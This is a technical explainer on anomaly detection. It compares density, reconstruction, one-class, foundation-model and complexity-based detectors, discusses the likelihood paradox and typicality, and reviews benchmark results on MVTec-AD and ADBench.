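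An isolation forest's training stage consists of making random cuts in the data. The algorithm picks a variable at random and splits the data at a random value between that variable's lowest and highest observations. It repeats this on each part until every observation is alone. These splits form a tree, and the algorithm builds many trees, usually from small samples of the data. Anomalies tend to be isolated after fewer cuts than other observations.

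Grubbs's test missed the two outliers in the readings 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 50 and 51 because they masked each other. With these readings, the first cut has an 88% chance of falling between 14 and 50, and one more cut then separates 50 from 51. On average, it takes about 2.1 cuts to isolate either outlier and about 4 to isolate 12. The outliers barely mask each other here, though a big cluster of anomalies could still cause masking.

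Ruff and colleagues put both kinds of method in a separate group called distance-based. They say these methods mostly agree with the review's definition of an anomaly, since they also look for regions where data are sparse. For instance, a large distance to the nearest neighbours is a sign of low density. These methods fall outside the formula because of how they work, but they can still find the same anomalies as the methods it covers.

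### One line of data and three answers

Methods that fit the formula, on the other hand, can disagree completely. Suppose the training data lie evenly along the line y = x between (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and the two new points are (10, 10) and (0.5, −0.5). The first is on the same line but far from the training data, while the second is close to the data but off the line.

PCA with one component keeps the diagonal. It reconstructs (10, 10) perfectly, so the point's score is zero, like that of every training point. It reconstructs (0.5, −0.5) as (0, 0), with an error of 0.5, and flags it.

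The smallest sphere that contains all the training data is a circle around the origin with a squared radius of 2. The point (10, 10) is an anomaly under this method because its squared distance from the origin is 200, while (0.5, −0.5) counts as normal because its squared distance is 0.5.

A Gaussian can measure both departures. The data's variance is 0.67 along the line and zero across it. Zero variance would give an infinite density, so the analyst has to assume a small spread across the line, such as a standard deviation of 0.1. The Gaussian's score is the squared distance from the mean in each direction, divided by the variance in that direction and added together. The score is 300 for (10, 10) and 50 for (0.5, −0.5), compared with at most 3 for the training points. A threshold of 9.2, which would exclude 1% of observations from a two-variable Gaussian, flags both points.

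| Model | Limit | Score of (10, 10) | Score of (0.5, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Just above 0 | 0, passes | 0.5, flagged |
| Sphere | 2 | 200, flagged | 0.5, passes |
| Tight Gaussian | 9.2 | 300, flagged | 50, flagged |

Whether the Gaussian model flags a point depends on the assumed spread. If the standard deviation across the line is 0.3 instead of 0.1, the score of (0.5, −0.5) falls to 5.6 and the point counts as normal.

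None of these answers is right for every purpose. Suppose x and y are the readings of two thermometers in the same room, measured as differences from the usual temperature. At (10, 10), both thermometers show that the room is far too hot. At (0.5, −0.5), the room is at about its usual temperature, but the readings differ. An engineer looking for a faulty thermometer would want PCA, while a fire alarm would need something more like the sphere.

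Both points are anomalies under the 2021 definition, because normal observations never occur at either. PCA and the sphere each miss one, even though both models fit the common formula. The formula unifies how detectors learn, but someone still has to choose a model that is sensitive to the departures from normal that matter.

A neural network doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that PCA and linear autoencoders can perfectly reconstruct points at any distance from the training data. They also use data on a diagonal line to show that a ReLU autoencoder can do the same.

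Suppose the code is x + y + 2, or zero if that is negative, and the decoder halves the code and subtracts 1 to get each coordinate. This autoencoder perfectly reconstructs all the training data, and also (10, 10), which has a code of 22. But (−10, −10) gets a code of zero, which the decoder turns into (−1, −1), an error of 162. If the encoder added 20 instead of 2, and the decoder subtracted 10 instead of 1, the autoencoder would reconstruct (−10, −10) perfectly too. Both versions fit the training data equally well, so we can't use that data to choose between them.

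### Learning from example anomalies

Known anomalies can help decide such cases. An engineer with a few readings from faulty thermometers could check which model flags them, or train a model on them.

The common formula includes labels, so a method can also train on labelled anomalies. *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019) extends Deep SVDD this way and calls the new method Deep SAD. A normal observation still adds its squared distance from c to the loss, but a labelled anomaly adds 1 divided by its squared distance. An anomaly at a squared distance of 0.5 adds 2, while one at 4 adds only 0.25. A network that mapped every input to c would now have an infinite loss, so the labelled anomalies also prevent collapse.

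Unlike an ordinary classifier, Deep SAD doesn't require the anomalies to resemble one another. It pushes each one away from c, in any direction.

Reconstruction methods need more care. Training an autoencoder to reconstruct anomalies poorly can become unstable because the reconstruction error can grow without limit, so researchers have capped it.

If no real anomalies are available, the analyst can invent some by drawing points uniformly from the data space and training a classifier to tell them from the normal data. With enough data, the classifier finds the density level set. But the method works badly with many variables. Suppose normal values take up half the range of each variable. With two variables, a quarter of the random points land in the normal region. With 20, about one in a million does, and most of the others are so obviously abnormal that the classifier learns little about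 where the boundary lies. For photographs, the invented anomalies would look like television static.

Outlier Exposure uses real data from elsewhere instead. For example, to train a detector whose normal class is cats, a researcher could take a huge collection of internet photographs and label them all as anomalies. The network then has to learn what distinguishes a cat from other things people photograph, which is much more useful than telling cats from static. For text, researchers can use the English Wikipedia in the same way.

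Some of these labels will be wrong, since a large collection of photographs probably contains cats. The collection may also not resemble the anomalies that turn up later. Photographs of cars and beaches would probably do little to help a factory find fine scratches on leather. Outlier Exposure assumes that anomalies are something like the borrowed data, rather than uniformly distributed, and the improvement depends on how true that is. Ruff and colleagues rank real anomalies as the most informative examples, followed by borrowed data and then invented points.

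### Describing normality in words

Since the 2021 review, many researchers have started to use foundation models, which are large models trained on very broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. *Foundation Models for Anomaly Detection* (Ren, Tang and colleagues, 2025) divides this work by whether the model serves as an encoder, a detector or an interpreter that explains a detector's findings.

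A pretrained encoder provides the feature map. The user passes normal images through it and can then apply a Gaussian, a sphere or a nearest-neighbour method to the resulting features. This fits the 2021 scheme easily, and the review already covers smaller pretrained networks used in the same way.

Some encoders also let the user describe in words what is normal. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one encoder for images and another for text, and it places a picture and a matching description close together. A detector called WinCLIP uses this to compare an image with descriptions of normal and damaged objects. If a photograph of leather is closer to the descriptions of damage than to those of normal leather, it gets a high anomaly score. WinCLIP doesn't need any images of normal leather, though an extended version, WinCLIP+, can also use a few.

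The wording of the descriptions affects the result. WinCLIP+ depends on hundreds of descriptions that people wrote. A later method, AnomalyCLIP, instead learns general descriptions of normality and abnormality that don't mention any particular object.

Other systems ask a model directly whether the input contains an anomaly. Ren and colleagues give the example "This is a photo of leather. Is there any anomaly in the image?" For sensor readings, a program first converts the numbers to text. SIGLLM, for instance, can ask a language model which parts of a series look anomalous, or it can have the model predict the next values and then flag actual readings that differ a lot from the prediction. The second approach is much like the 2009 survey's advice to predict behaviour from its context.

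Early attempts to ask language models which items were abnormal sometimes failed in ways that a classical detector would not. Some models matched values to the wrong positions in a list, named positions beyond its end or called every item abnormal. Ren and colleagues conclude that language models need carefully designed prompts and further training to work as detectors. However, the newest models in their survey are from the generation of GPT-4 and Llama 3, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so these failures may now be less common.

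A detector that follows written instructions doesn't need to minimise anything on the user's own data, so it is outside the 2021 formula, like the nearest-neighbour methods. The user describes the definition's law of normality instead of estimating it. The description can include distinctions that the data don't contain. For example, a factory could say that variations in colour are acceptable but scratches are not, even if all its photographs show leather of the same brown.

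But the model learned what a scratch looks like in earlier training, which the factory can't inspect, and a description doesn't give a false alarm rate. To set a threshold for a chosen α, the factory still has to collect normal leather and measure how much of it the detector flags.

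## Does low probability make something an anomaly?

Ruff and colleagues define an anomaly as an observation that falls where the density of normal data is low. But researchers have found obvious anomalies with very high densities, and have shown that changing the scale can reverse which of two observations has the lower density.

### Handwritten digits in a model of clothing

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) ran an experiment that many later papers have tried to explain. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, they trained a normalizing flow called Glow on FashionMNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothes. They calculated the density, or likelihood, that the model assigned to new pictures of clothes and to handwritten digits. They repeated the test with a model trained on CIFAR-10, which contains colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and used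 photographs of house numbers (SVHN) as the unfamiliar images.

They report results in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of pixel values. As with the bank's anomaly score, a lower figure means a higher density.

| Training images | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Clothes | 2.958 | 1.833 (digits) |
| Animals and vehicles | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |

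Each clothing image has 784 pixels, so a gap of 1.125 bits per pixel is 882 bits per image. The density of a typical digit image is therefore about 2^882 times that of a typical clothing image, and a detector that flags low densities would flag the clothing first. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) cites an AUC of 6.4% for Glow on the second pair, which is far worse than guessing.

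The effect also appeared in two other kinds of generative model, and averaging five separately trained copies of Glow didn't remove it. But a model trained on house numbers did not give higher densities to images of animals and vehicles, so the effect ran in only one direction.

The card example shows how this can happen. Suppose a second cardholder's payments also average €40, but with a standard deviation of only €2. Under the first cardholder's bell curve, the first cardholder's payments have an average anomaly score of 3.72 and the second's average 3.24. The second cardholder's payments look more normal because they stay closer to the peak. In a picture, small differences in score like this can add up over hundreds of pixels.

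Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern in the photographs. The two collections have similar average pixel values, but the pixel variance of the house numbers is 11% to 21% lower, depending on the colour channel. Moving all the pixels of a picture towards mid-grey raised its density further, and pictures of a single plain colour had the highest density. Their calculation is approximate and covers only flows that stretch space equally everywhere, but it matches the direction of the effect.

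Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, use a more general formula from earlier work. If a model has learned the normal distribution P perfectly, and the unfamiliar data follow a distribution Q, then

average log density of normal data − average log density of unfamiliar data = KL(Q‖P) + H(Q) − H(P)

Here H is the entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, and KL(Q‖P) measures how much Q differs from P. For the two cardholders, KL is 1.13 and the difference in entropy is −1.61, so the total is −0.48, which equals 3.24 − 3.72. A perfect model of P can therefore give higher densities to data from Q than to data from P, if Q's entropy is low enough.

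### Is the model or the definition at fault?

Perfect models may not be the right comparison for pictures. If handwritten digits never appear among clothing pictures, the true density of clothing pictures at a digit is zero. The definition then correctly makes the digit an anomaly, and the error would be in Glow's estimate of the density.

Some evidence supports this. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) reports that the effect is milder in flows without convolutions (small filters that scan across an image). *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) attributes the effect to models whose shape doesn't suit the data, like the single Gaussian in the ring example.

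It is also puzzling that these models never produce digits when they generate pictures. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* that a region can have a very high density and still contain almost no probability, if it is small enough. Suppose a model spreads nearly all its probability evenly between 0 and 1, but puts one millionth of it in an interval near 5 that is only a hundred-millionth wide. The density in that interval is then 100, compared with about 1 for the normal data, but only one sample in a million would land there. Training does almost nothing to correct this mistake, because misplacing a millionth of the probability barely lowers the density of the training data.

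Simple pictures are especially likely to fall in such regions because they vary in fewer ways. For each picture, Kamkari and colleagues therefore estimate the number of directions in which the model's density stays high nearby. They accept a picture as normal only if both this number and the density are high.

Kim and Yoon propose a different fix, which adds random noise to every picture before the flow scores it. Pictures that a separate pretrained network scores as less like the training images get more noise. This put the densities in the expected order on ten pairs of image collections. But the method worked about as well when the flow received only the noise, which suggests that the recognition came mostly from the pretrained network.

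The problem is much rarer outside raw images. Kim and colleagues tested a simple flow on 47 tabular data sets, training it only on normal data. It had the highest average AUC of 14 methods, at 85.8%, and fell below 50% on just one data set, where most of the other methods did too. On image and text features from pretrained networks, it beat the other deep methods on nine of ten data sets, though it was no better than guessing on one set of film reviews.

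They attribute the difference to the number of variables and how strongly those variables are related. In one experiment, they gradually reduced photographs from 1,024 components to 30, and the AUC for detecting house numbers rose from 8% to 35%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. A density threshold therefore seems reasonable for payments or blood tests but risky for raw pixels. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still lists the problem as a limit of density-based detection.

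### High density where no data fall

Having many variables causes trouble even when the density is exactly right. Suppose the bank judges a run of 100 payments by their joint density, as the 2021 review suggests for collective anomalies. The run with the highest joint density is 100 payments of exactly €40. The bank would suspect that a program was making these payments, but under the definition this is the most normal run possible.

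The standard illustration is a Gaussian with 1,000 independent variables, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is highest at the origin, where every variable is zero. A sample's squared distance from the origin is the sum of 1,000 squares that average 1 each, so it is usually close to 1,000, and the distance is close to √1,000, or 31.6. About 99% of samples lie between 29.8 and 33.4 from the origin, and only about one in ten million lies within 28 of it.

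Samples rarely fall near the centre because that region has so little volume. The density at the origin is about 10^217 times the density at a distance of 31.6. But a ball of radius 10 has only 10^−500 times the volume of a ball of radius 31.6, and this difference in volume far outweighs the higher density.

At the 5% level, the definition's normal region is the whole ball of radius 32.8, including the empty centre. If anomalies are equally likely everywhere, fewer than one in 10^41 of those inside the ball will be within 29.8 of the origin, so accepting the centre makes a detector miss almost no extra anomalies. But real faults aren't spread evenly. A broken instrument may well return 1,000 zeros, which the detector would accept as normal.

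Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest instead checking whether an observation is in the typical set, which contains the observations whose score (the negative logarithm of the density) is close to the average for normal data. A score can therefore be suspicious for being too low as well as too high.

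In the Gaussian example, the score of an observation at distance r from the origin differs from the average by ½|1,000 − r²|. At the origin the difference is 500, while the scores of genuine samples have a standard deviation of about 22, so the test flags the origin.

The test can also use a batch's average score. It sets the threshold by repeatedly drawing batches from normal data that the model didn't train on. The bank's run of 100 payments of €40 has an average score of 3.22. The average scores of genuine runs have a mean of 3.72 and a standard deviation of 0.07, so the suspicious run is about seven standard deviations below that mean.

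Nalisnick and colleagues' test detected several of the image collections that density alone had missed, but its results for the same pair of collections varied drastically between generative models. It also can't detect another distribution whose typical set lies inside that of the normal data.

This happens partly because the test reduces each observation to one number. In the Gaussian example, the point (31.6, 0, 0, …, 0) has one variable 31.6 standard deviations from its average and the other 999 exactly zero. Nobody would accept it as a normal sample, but its distance from the origin is 31.6, so it passes both the typicality test and the density threshold.

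*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) develops a more general version of the test. It worked well on the earlier image problems, which suggests that the failures of plain density don't prove that the models were poor. But plain density did better than typicality on the 47 tables that Kim and colleagues used.

### How a change of scale reverses the verdict

So far we have taken for granted how each observation is written down. Suppose the gaps between calls to a help desk follow an exponential distribution with an average of one minute. The density at a gap of x minutes is e^−x, which is highest at zero and falls steadily. The smallest region holding 95% of the probability runs from zero to 3.0 minutes, so a detector at the 5% level flags a gap of 4 minutes but not one of 0.001 minutes.

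Suppose the analyst records the logarithm of each gap instead. As with normalizing flows, the old density is the new one times the slope of the conversion. The slope of the logarithm at x is 1/x, so the new density is x times the old one. The smallest region with 95% of the probability now corresponds to gaps between about 0.042 and 4.77 minutes. The detector flags the gap of 0.001 minutes and accepts the gap of 4 minutes.

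| Gap | Density in minutes | Density in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 0.018 | 0.073 |
| 0.001 minutes | 0.999 | 0.001 |

The logarithm spreads out the very short gaps, which lowers their density, and squeezes the long ones together, but it doesn't change the calls or their probabilities.

Hyndman and colleagues' version of the definition has the same problem. For the 4-minute gap, the share of observations with a density as low or lower is 1.8% in minutes and 9.5% in logarithms. For the short gap, it is 99.9% in minutes and 0.11% in logarithms. Their version is affected by any conversion that stretches some parts of the scale more than others, though not by a switch from euros to cents.

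In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) start from the principle that, with unlimited data, a reversible change in how the data are written shouldn't affect which points a detector flags, because no information is lost. They then prove that such a change can put the observations in almost any order of density. It can also make the density the same everywhere, so that neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can flag anything. With two or more variables, it can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

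People are unlikely to use most of these conversions, and for some data one scale seems natural. But the help desk has good reasons to use either scale here, and the pixel values in a photograph already depend on how the camera processed the light.

Using probabilities instead of densities doesn't fully solve the problem. If 5% of a cardholder's purchases are abroad and the bank records them under one code, "abroad" has a probability of 5%. If it uses a separate code for each of 200 countries, the average probability per code is 0.025%, and the same purchases look much rarer.

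### Three ways to reply

One reply is to fix a reference measure, which means stating what the density is "per". The analyst can choose density per minute or density per log-minute, which are different quantities, and keep to it whatever scale the data are recorded in. But this choice amounts to an assumption about how anomalies are distributed, because a density threshold suits anomalies spread evenly over the chosen scale, whether that is minutes or log-minutes.

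Another reply is to make that assumption openly and use the likelihood ratio p+(x) / p−(x). A conversion multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. If the help desk is worried about breakdowns, during which gaps follow an exponential distribution with an average of 10 minutes, the ratio is 0.27 for the 4-minute gap and 10 for the short one, whether gaps are measured in minutes or in logarithms. The long gap is therefore more suspicious. If the desk is instead worried about software that records the same call twice, with an average gap of 0.01 minutes, the short gap is more suspicious because its ratio is 0.011, while the long gap's is enormous.

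For images, researchers have used a second model as the denominator, which may be a model of backgrounds or the file length from an ordinary image compressor. Dividing by it can correct for the high density of simple pictures, but the result depends on whether the second model resembles the anomalies.

The analyst can also choose a representation to suit the task, such as minutes for finding breakdowns or logarithms for finding duplicates. Le Lan and Dinh accept that this can work, but point out that the data can't show which representation is right. Hyndman and colleagues make one such choice by rotating and rescaling the data so that the variables are uncorrelated and have about the same spread. This helps a kernel estimate the density but doesn't change which points have the lowest true density, whereas taking logarithms first could.

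Each reply works, but only because it adds information about what the analyst wants to find.

### Observations with short descriptions

Algorithmic information theory offers a way to recognise 1,000 zeros, or 100 identical payments, without listing such cases in advance. Every sequence of 1,000 fair coin flips has the same probability, 2^−1000, so probability alone can't explain why 1,000 heads in a row would surprise people. But that sequence has a much shorter description than most sequences.

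Ebtekar, Wang and Janzing (2025), in *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation*, use this idea to score anomalies. The score, called randomness deficiency, is

δ(x) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x | P)

The first part is the number of bits that an ideal code for the distribution P uses for x. The second, called Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x when given a description of P. If a 30-bit program can print 1,000 heads, that sequence scores 1,000 − 30 = 970. A typical sequence scores about zero, because no program much shorter than the sequence can print it.

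Under P, the chance of a score of k bits or more is at most 2^−k, so a threshold of 10 bits gives a false alarm rate of at most one in 1,024.

The score is universal among detectors that keep to a similar limit on false alarms and whose scores a program can at least approximate from below. If any such detector gives an observation a high score, the universal score is also high, apart from a constant that doesn't depend on the observation. It can therefore detect patterns that nobody thought to look for. The origin of the 1,000-variable Gaussian and the point (31.6, 0, 0, …, 0) both get high scores because they have short descriptions.

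No program can calculate the score. Finding the shortest program that prints x would require running all the shorter ones, but some of them never stop, and there is no general way to tell these from programs that will eventually print x. An ordinary compression program can show that x has a short description, but it can't rule one out. For example, it would find no pattern in the first million binary digits of π, although a short program can print them. The constant is also a problem, since it depends on the programming language and could easily be larger than the whole score for a single payment.

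The score is universal over ways of departing from P, but somebody still has to choose P, which defines what is normal. Under the bank's bell curve, a payment of exactly €40.00 has a probability of about 0.0004, which is 11.3 bits. That amount is the curve's average, which a program can print in very few bits, so the payment may look suspicious. But if the cardholder has a €40 subscription that accounts for 5% of payments, the correct P gives only 4.3 bits, which leaves little to explain.

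Ebtekar and colleagues present their work as a theory for interpreting scores, not as a new detector. Their main result is that if x causes y, and the mechanisms are independent, the score of the pair is the score of x plus the score of y given x, up to a constant. For example, if a power cut warms a cold store, the power supply has a high score but the temperature has a low score given the power cut, so an engineer would know to repair the power supply.

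### Are detectors answering the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a broader criticism in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Out-of-distribution detection means deciding whether an input comes from a distribution other than the one a model was trained on. Most methods use a classifier, such as a network trained to tell cats from dogs, and check either whether the classifier's output is uncertain or whether its internal features for the input are far from those for the training images. Li and colleagues argue that neither check shows which distribution the input came from.

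A classifier can be unsure about normal images. Many photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, contain several objects, so more than one label may be right. When Li and colleagues tested how well methods based on uncertainty could tell such photographs from images of unfamiliar objects, the AUC was only about 60%. A classifier can also be confident about something it has never seen. With thresholds that accepted 95% of normal images, these methods missed more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones on average across 14 models.

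Features fail for a related reason. A network learns only the distinctions its training requires. One trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs almost the same features as cats, and a detector based on distance between features had an AUC of 54%. Larger models did better, but even for the largest one tested, a simple classifier trained on the features of both normal and unfamiliar images had an error of more than 5%.

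Density models may seem to avoid these problems, but Li and colleagues object to them too. A density model estimates how common an observation is among normal data. To find the odds that an observation comes from elsewhere, one needs

odds = (p−(x) / p+(x)) × (number of anomalies / number of normal observations)

In the card example, suppose there is one fraud per 1,000 genuine payments, and fraud amounts follow a Gaussian with an average of €90 and a standard deviation of €20. The middle threshold flags both a €65 payment and a €90 payment, but the chance of fraud is only about 0.5% at €65 and more than 99% at €90.

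This also means a better density model can be a worse detector. In one example from Li and colleagues, normal data follow a Gaussian with an average of 0 and anomalies follow one with an average of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct model of the normal data gives an AUC of 85.5%, because it scores values below 0 as just as anomalous as values equally far above it. A model whose average is far too low flags only high values, and its AUC approaches 92.1%.

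The example is a little unfair, because only someone who knew that the anomalies had high values would choose the wrong model. If the anomalies averaged −2 instead, that model's AUC would be 7.9%. But a similar conflict appeared in real data. Li and colleagues made a density model of ImageNet features less accurate in steps, and it detected unfamiliar images better at every step. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that partly trained models mostly detect unfamiliar data better than fully trained ones.

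The most natural remedy is to train a classifier with an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues tried this with keyboards and porcupines as the normal classes, and cups and skyscrapers as examples for the extra class. The classifier put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice. They also doubt that typicality is the answer, because it has several versions and the choice between them can be arbitrary.

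Their criticism applies most directly to anyone who wants to know where an observation came from. Li and colleagues distinguish this question from anomaly detection, in which a rare observation from the normal distribution can also count as an anomaly. An anomaly detector that flags a LaPerm among cats is therefore correct. But a bank wants to know whether a payment is fraudulent rather than just rare, so the criticism applies to the bank.

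Li and colleagues call for methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. This is hard because their formula requires the density of the anomalies, which nobody can estimate from data for a kind of fault that has never occurred.

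## Do tests show that one method is best?

Most developers don't know the density of the anomalies, so they can't calculate which detector will work best. Instead, they run several detectors on data with known anomalies and compare the results. A standard dataset for such comparisons is called a benchmark. Somebody has to decide which of its observations count as anomalies, so every benchmark contains a definition of an anomaly, even if nobody has written it down.

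### Three ways to build a benchmark

Ruff and colleagues describe three ways to build a test. The easiest is to take a dataset made for classification, call one or more of its classes normal and treat the others as anomalies. A researcher might train a detector on cats and test it on dogs and trucks. An anomaly is then a member of another class. Such a test doesn't include a cat photographed through a cracked lens, and it counts a false alarm if the detector flags a LaPerm, because a LaPerm is a cat.

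Researchers can also create anomalies by damaging normal data, for example by adding noise to photographs. This gives them as many anomalies as they want, so they can measure error rates precisely. An anomaly is then whatever damage the researchers add, which may not resemble the damage that occurs in practice.

The third way is to collect real anomalies and have an expert label them, which Ruff and colleagues consider ideal. For images, the expert can also mark which pixels are abnormal. The expert then decides what counts as an anomaly, and that definition can vary as much as the labels on the thyroid records did. Real anomalies are also scarce, so the collection may leave out some kinds.

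### Nine methods on digits and factory products

The 2021 review compares nine methods on two benchmarks, MNIST-C and MVTec-AD. MNIST-C consists of handwritten digits with 15 kinds of artificial damage. MVTec-AD has photographs of 15 materials and products, such as tiles and toothbrushes, some with real manufacturing defects. For MNIST-C, Ruff and colleagues trained each method on undamaged digits and tested it on each kind of damage. For MVTec-AD, they trained a separate model for each material or product.

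The table gives the AUC of five of the methods on some of these tests. The deep one-class model is Deep SVDD. The GAN method uses a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

| Test | Kernel density | PCA | Autoencoder | GAN | Deep one-class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: brightness | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 13.7% |
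| Digits: glass blur | 8.0% | 70.7% | 99.6% | 100% | 31.1% |
| Digits: scale | 5.0% | 14.5% | 40.4% | 68.1% | 79.8% |
| Products: tile | 68.9% | 56.4% | 51.8% | 74.1% | 96.5% |
| Products: screw | 36.9% | 67.9% | 77.9% | 99.6% | 86.9% |
| Products: toothbrush | 93.3% | 98.3% | 49.4% | 70.8% | 96.4% |
| Products: wood | 94.7% | 90.4% | 88.5% | 74.5% | 91.6% |

The deep one-class model scores 13.7% on changes in brightness, where seven of the other methods score 100% and the eighth scores 99%. It therefore ranks most of the altered digits as more normal than the untouched ones. But on the factory photographs, it scores highest on nine of the 15 products. The GAN does better than the deep one-class model on the digits, averaging 95.9% against 69.2%, but worse on the products, averaging 77.5% against 87.9%.

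The simplest methods sometimes do best too. PCA comes first on pills and ties for first on toothbrushes, and a single Gaussian is best at detecting spattered digits. Kernel density estimation does very badly on blurred digits, probably because blurring removes detail and brings a picture closer to the average. The same weakness led Glow to rate plain images as more likely.

Some of these differences are too small to trust. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) lists 79 test images for wood, of which 60 show defects. With only 19 images of wood without defects, one image can change the AUC by up to 5.3 percentage points, which is more than the 3.1 points by which kernel density estimation leads the deep one-class model on wood.

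### The detector that reacted to the wood grain

Ruff and colleagues were surprised that kernel density estimation came first on wood, since it only compares pixels and doesn't learn features. One possible reason was that the defects were simple things such as small holes and stains. To check, they rewrote the method as an equivalent neural network and traced each score back to the pixels that contributed most to it.

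For a board with a liquid stain, the high score came mainly from the vertical grain that runs through the whole picture, not from the stain. Other pictures of wood gave similar results. The detector got its 94.7% because the grain patterns it scored highly happened to occur with defects in this test set. Ruff and colleagues compare it to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its master's unintended reactions. If a factory's next delivery of wood had a different grain, the detector might stop working.

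To correct this, they changed the kernel so that it in effect blurs each picture horizontally before comparing it with others. Suppose, for example, that four neighbouring pixels on an unstained board have brightnesses of 60, 40, 60 and 40. On another unstained board, the grain is shifted by one pixel, giving 40, 60, 40 and 60. A stain on the first board darkens every pixel by 10, giving 50, 30, 50 and 30. The squared distance from the first board before staining is 1,600 for the board with shifted grain but only 400 for the stained one. If the detector first averages neighbouring pixels, both unstained boards become 50 throughout and the stained one becomes 40, so only the stained board differs.

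With the new kernel, the AUC on wood fell from 94.7% to 87%. Ruff and colleagues consider the lower figure a more realistic estimate of how well kernel density estimation would work on new wood. But the new kernel only partly corrected the problem, since the similarity between the pixels behind the scores and the pixels that experts had marked as defective rose only from 0.34 to 0.38, where 1 would be a perfect match.

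Other methods may also have benefited from the grain. SVDD, which is closely related to kernel density estimation, scored 94.1% on wood. Even a perfect score doesn't show that a detector is responding to the right thing. Three methods scored 100% on digits with inverted stripes, but kernel density estimation reacted partly to the digit itself, the deep one-class model to vertical edges, and the autoencoder partly to the corners of the picture. The three methods would probably fail in different ways on other kinds of damage.

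Ruff and colleagues suggest other remedies, such as collecting defect-free boards with strong grain and defective boards without it, or combining several detectors. Someone has to notice the problem before using any of these, which is much easier when an expert has marked the defects.

### Newer results on factory images

Methods for factory images have improved a great deal since 2021. CodeSOTA's *MVTec AD* (2026), a ranking from April, lists an average AUC of 99.6% for SimpleNet and 99.1% for PatchCore, two such methods. This benchmark leaves little room for improvement, and differences of less than a percentage point could easily be due to chance in training.

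A high score on MVTec-AD doesn't guarantee a high rank elsewhere. *MambaADv2* (2026) compares seven methods on Real-IAD, a newer collection of product images. SimpleNet has the lowest AUC of the seven on audio jacks, bottle caps, button batteries, end caps, erasers and fire hoods, between 63.1% and 85.3%. These figures measure how well a method finds defective pixels rather than how well it flags whole images, so they aren't directly comparable with the 99.6%, but the drop from first to last is still striking.

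The ranking also depends on the measure. On erasers, the method RD4AD has an AUC of 99.5% and DeSTSeg has 95.8%. But DeSTSeg has the higher average precision (a summary of precision over all thresholds), with 52.7% compared with 30.8%. As with card fraud, the AUC can look too good here, because defects usually cover only a small part of a picture. *ISP-AD* (2025), which tests methods on another collection of real defects, also finds that pixel AUCs above 99% can be misleading, and that performance depends strongly on the imaging method, the preprocessing and what the defects look like.

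Even on MVTec-AD, results depend on how a model is trained. *Exploring Multimodal Prompts For Unsupervised Continuous Anomaly Detection* (2026) trains a single model on the 15 products one after another, as a factory that keeps adding products might. Trained this way, a method called CFA has an average AUC of 62.3%, and one called CSFlow has 53.9%. CFA is far better on hazelnuts (90.3% to 26.9%), but CSFlow is better on carpets (97.8% to 83.4%). Both score above 98% on zippers, which come last in the list, so they had probably forgotten much of what they learned earlier.

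MVTec, the company behind the original benchmark, has released a harder one called MVTec AD 2. It has eight scenarios and more than 8,000 images, and tests whether detectors still work when the lighting changes. Researchers submit their results to a public server for official scoring, which should make it harder to adjust a method to the test images.

### From 57 tables to 2,446

ADBench, Han and colleagues' 2022 comparison, was much broader than the 2021 review's test. It compared 30 methods (14 unsupervised, 7 semi-supervised and 9 supervised) on tables of data. Of the 57 data sets, 47 already existed, and the researchers made the other ten by using pretrained networks to convert images and texts into features. They trained each method with its default settings on 70% of the data and tested it on the rest.

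None of the 14 unsupervised methods was statistically better than all the others. Deep SVDD was among the worst, which Han and colleagues say is because deep methods are hard to train and tune without labels.

Labelling only 1% of the anomalies was enough for most semi-supervised methods to beat the best unsupervised one. Their median AUC at that level was 75.6%, compared with 60.8% for fully supervised methods. Most fully supervised methods needed labels for 10% of the anomalies to beat the best unsupervised method.

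On the artificial data with only one type of anomaly, two unsupervised methods mostly beat the methods that use labels. LOF did so for local anomalies, and the distance to the kth nearest neighbour did so for global ones, which lie far from all the normal data. Labels were more useful for anomalies that form clusters, because a few examples are enough to show where a cluster is.

Han and colleagues also copied the anomalies so that each appeared up to six times. This reduced the AUC of unsupervised methods by a median of 16%, but had almost no effect on methods that used labels. Like the worm in the 2009 survey, the copies made anomalies too common for detectors that rely on anomalies being rare.

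Röchner and colleagues question whether an average over so many different data sets means much. They invented a deliberately crude detector called Quantiles, which checks each variable separately. An observation's score is the share of its variables that fall in the lowest or highest 5% of the training data. A patient with six measurements, two of them extreme, would score 0.33.

Quantiles came second of five methods on ADBench. The other four included Deep SVDD and two newer deep-learning methods, but the differences between Quantiles and the others weren't statistically significant. Quantiles can't find an anomaly at the centre of a ring of normal points, because neither of the point's coordinates is extreme. A method can therefore rank well on ADBench without solving a problem that the 2009 survey used as an illustration.

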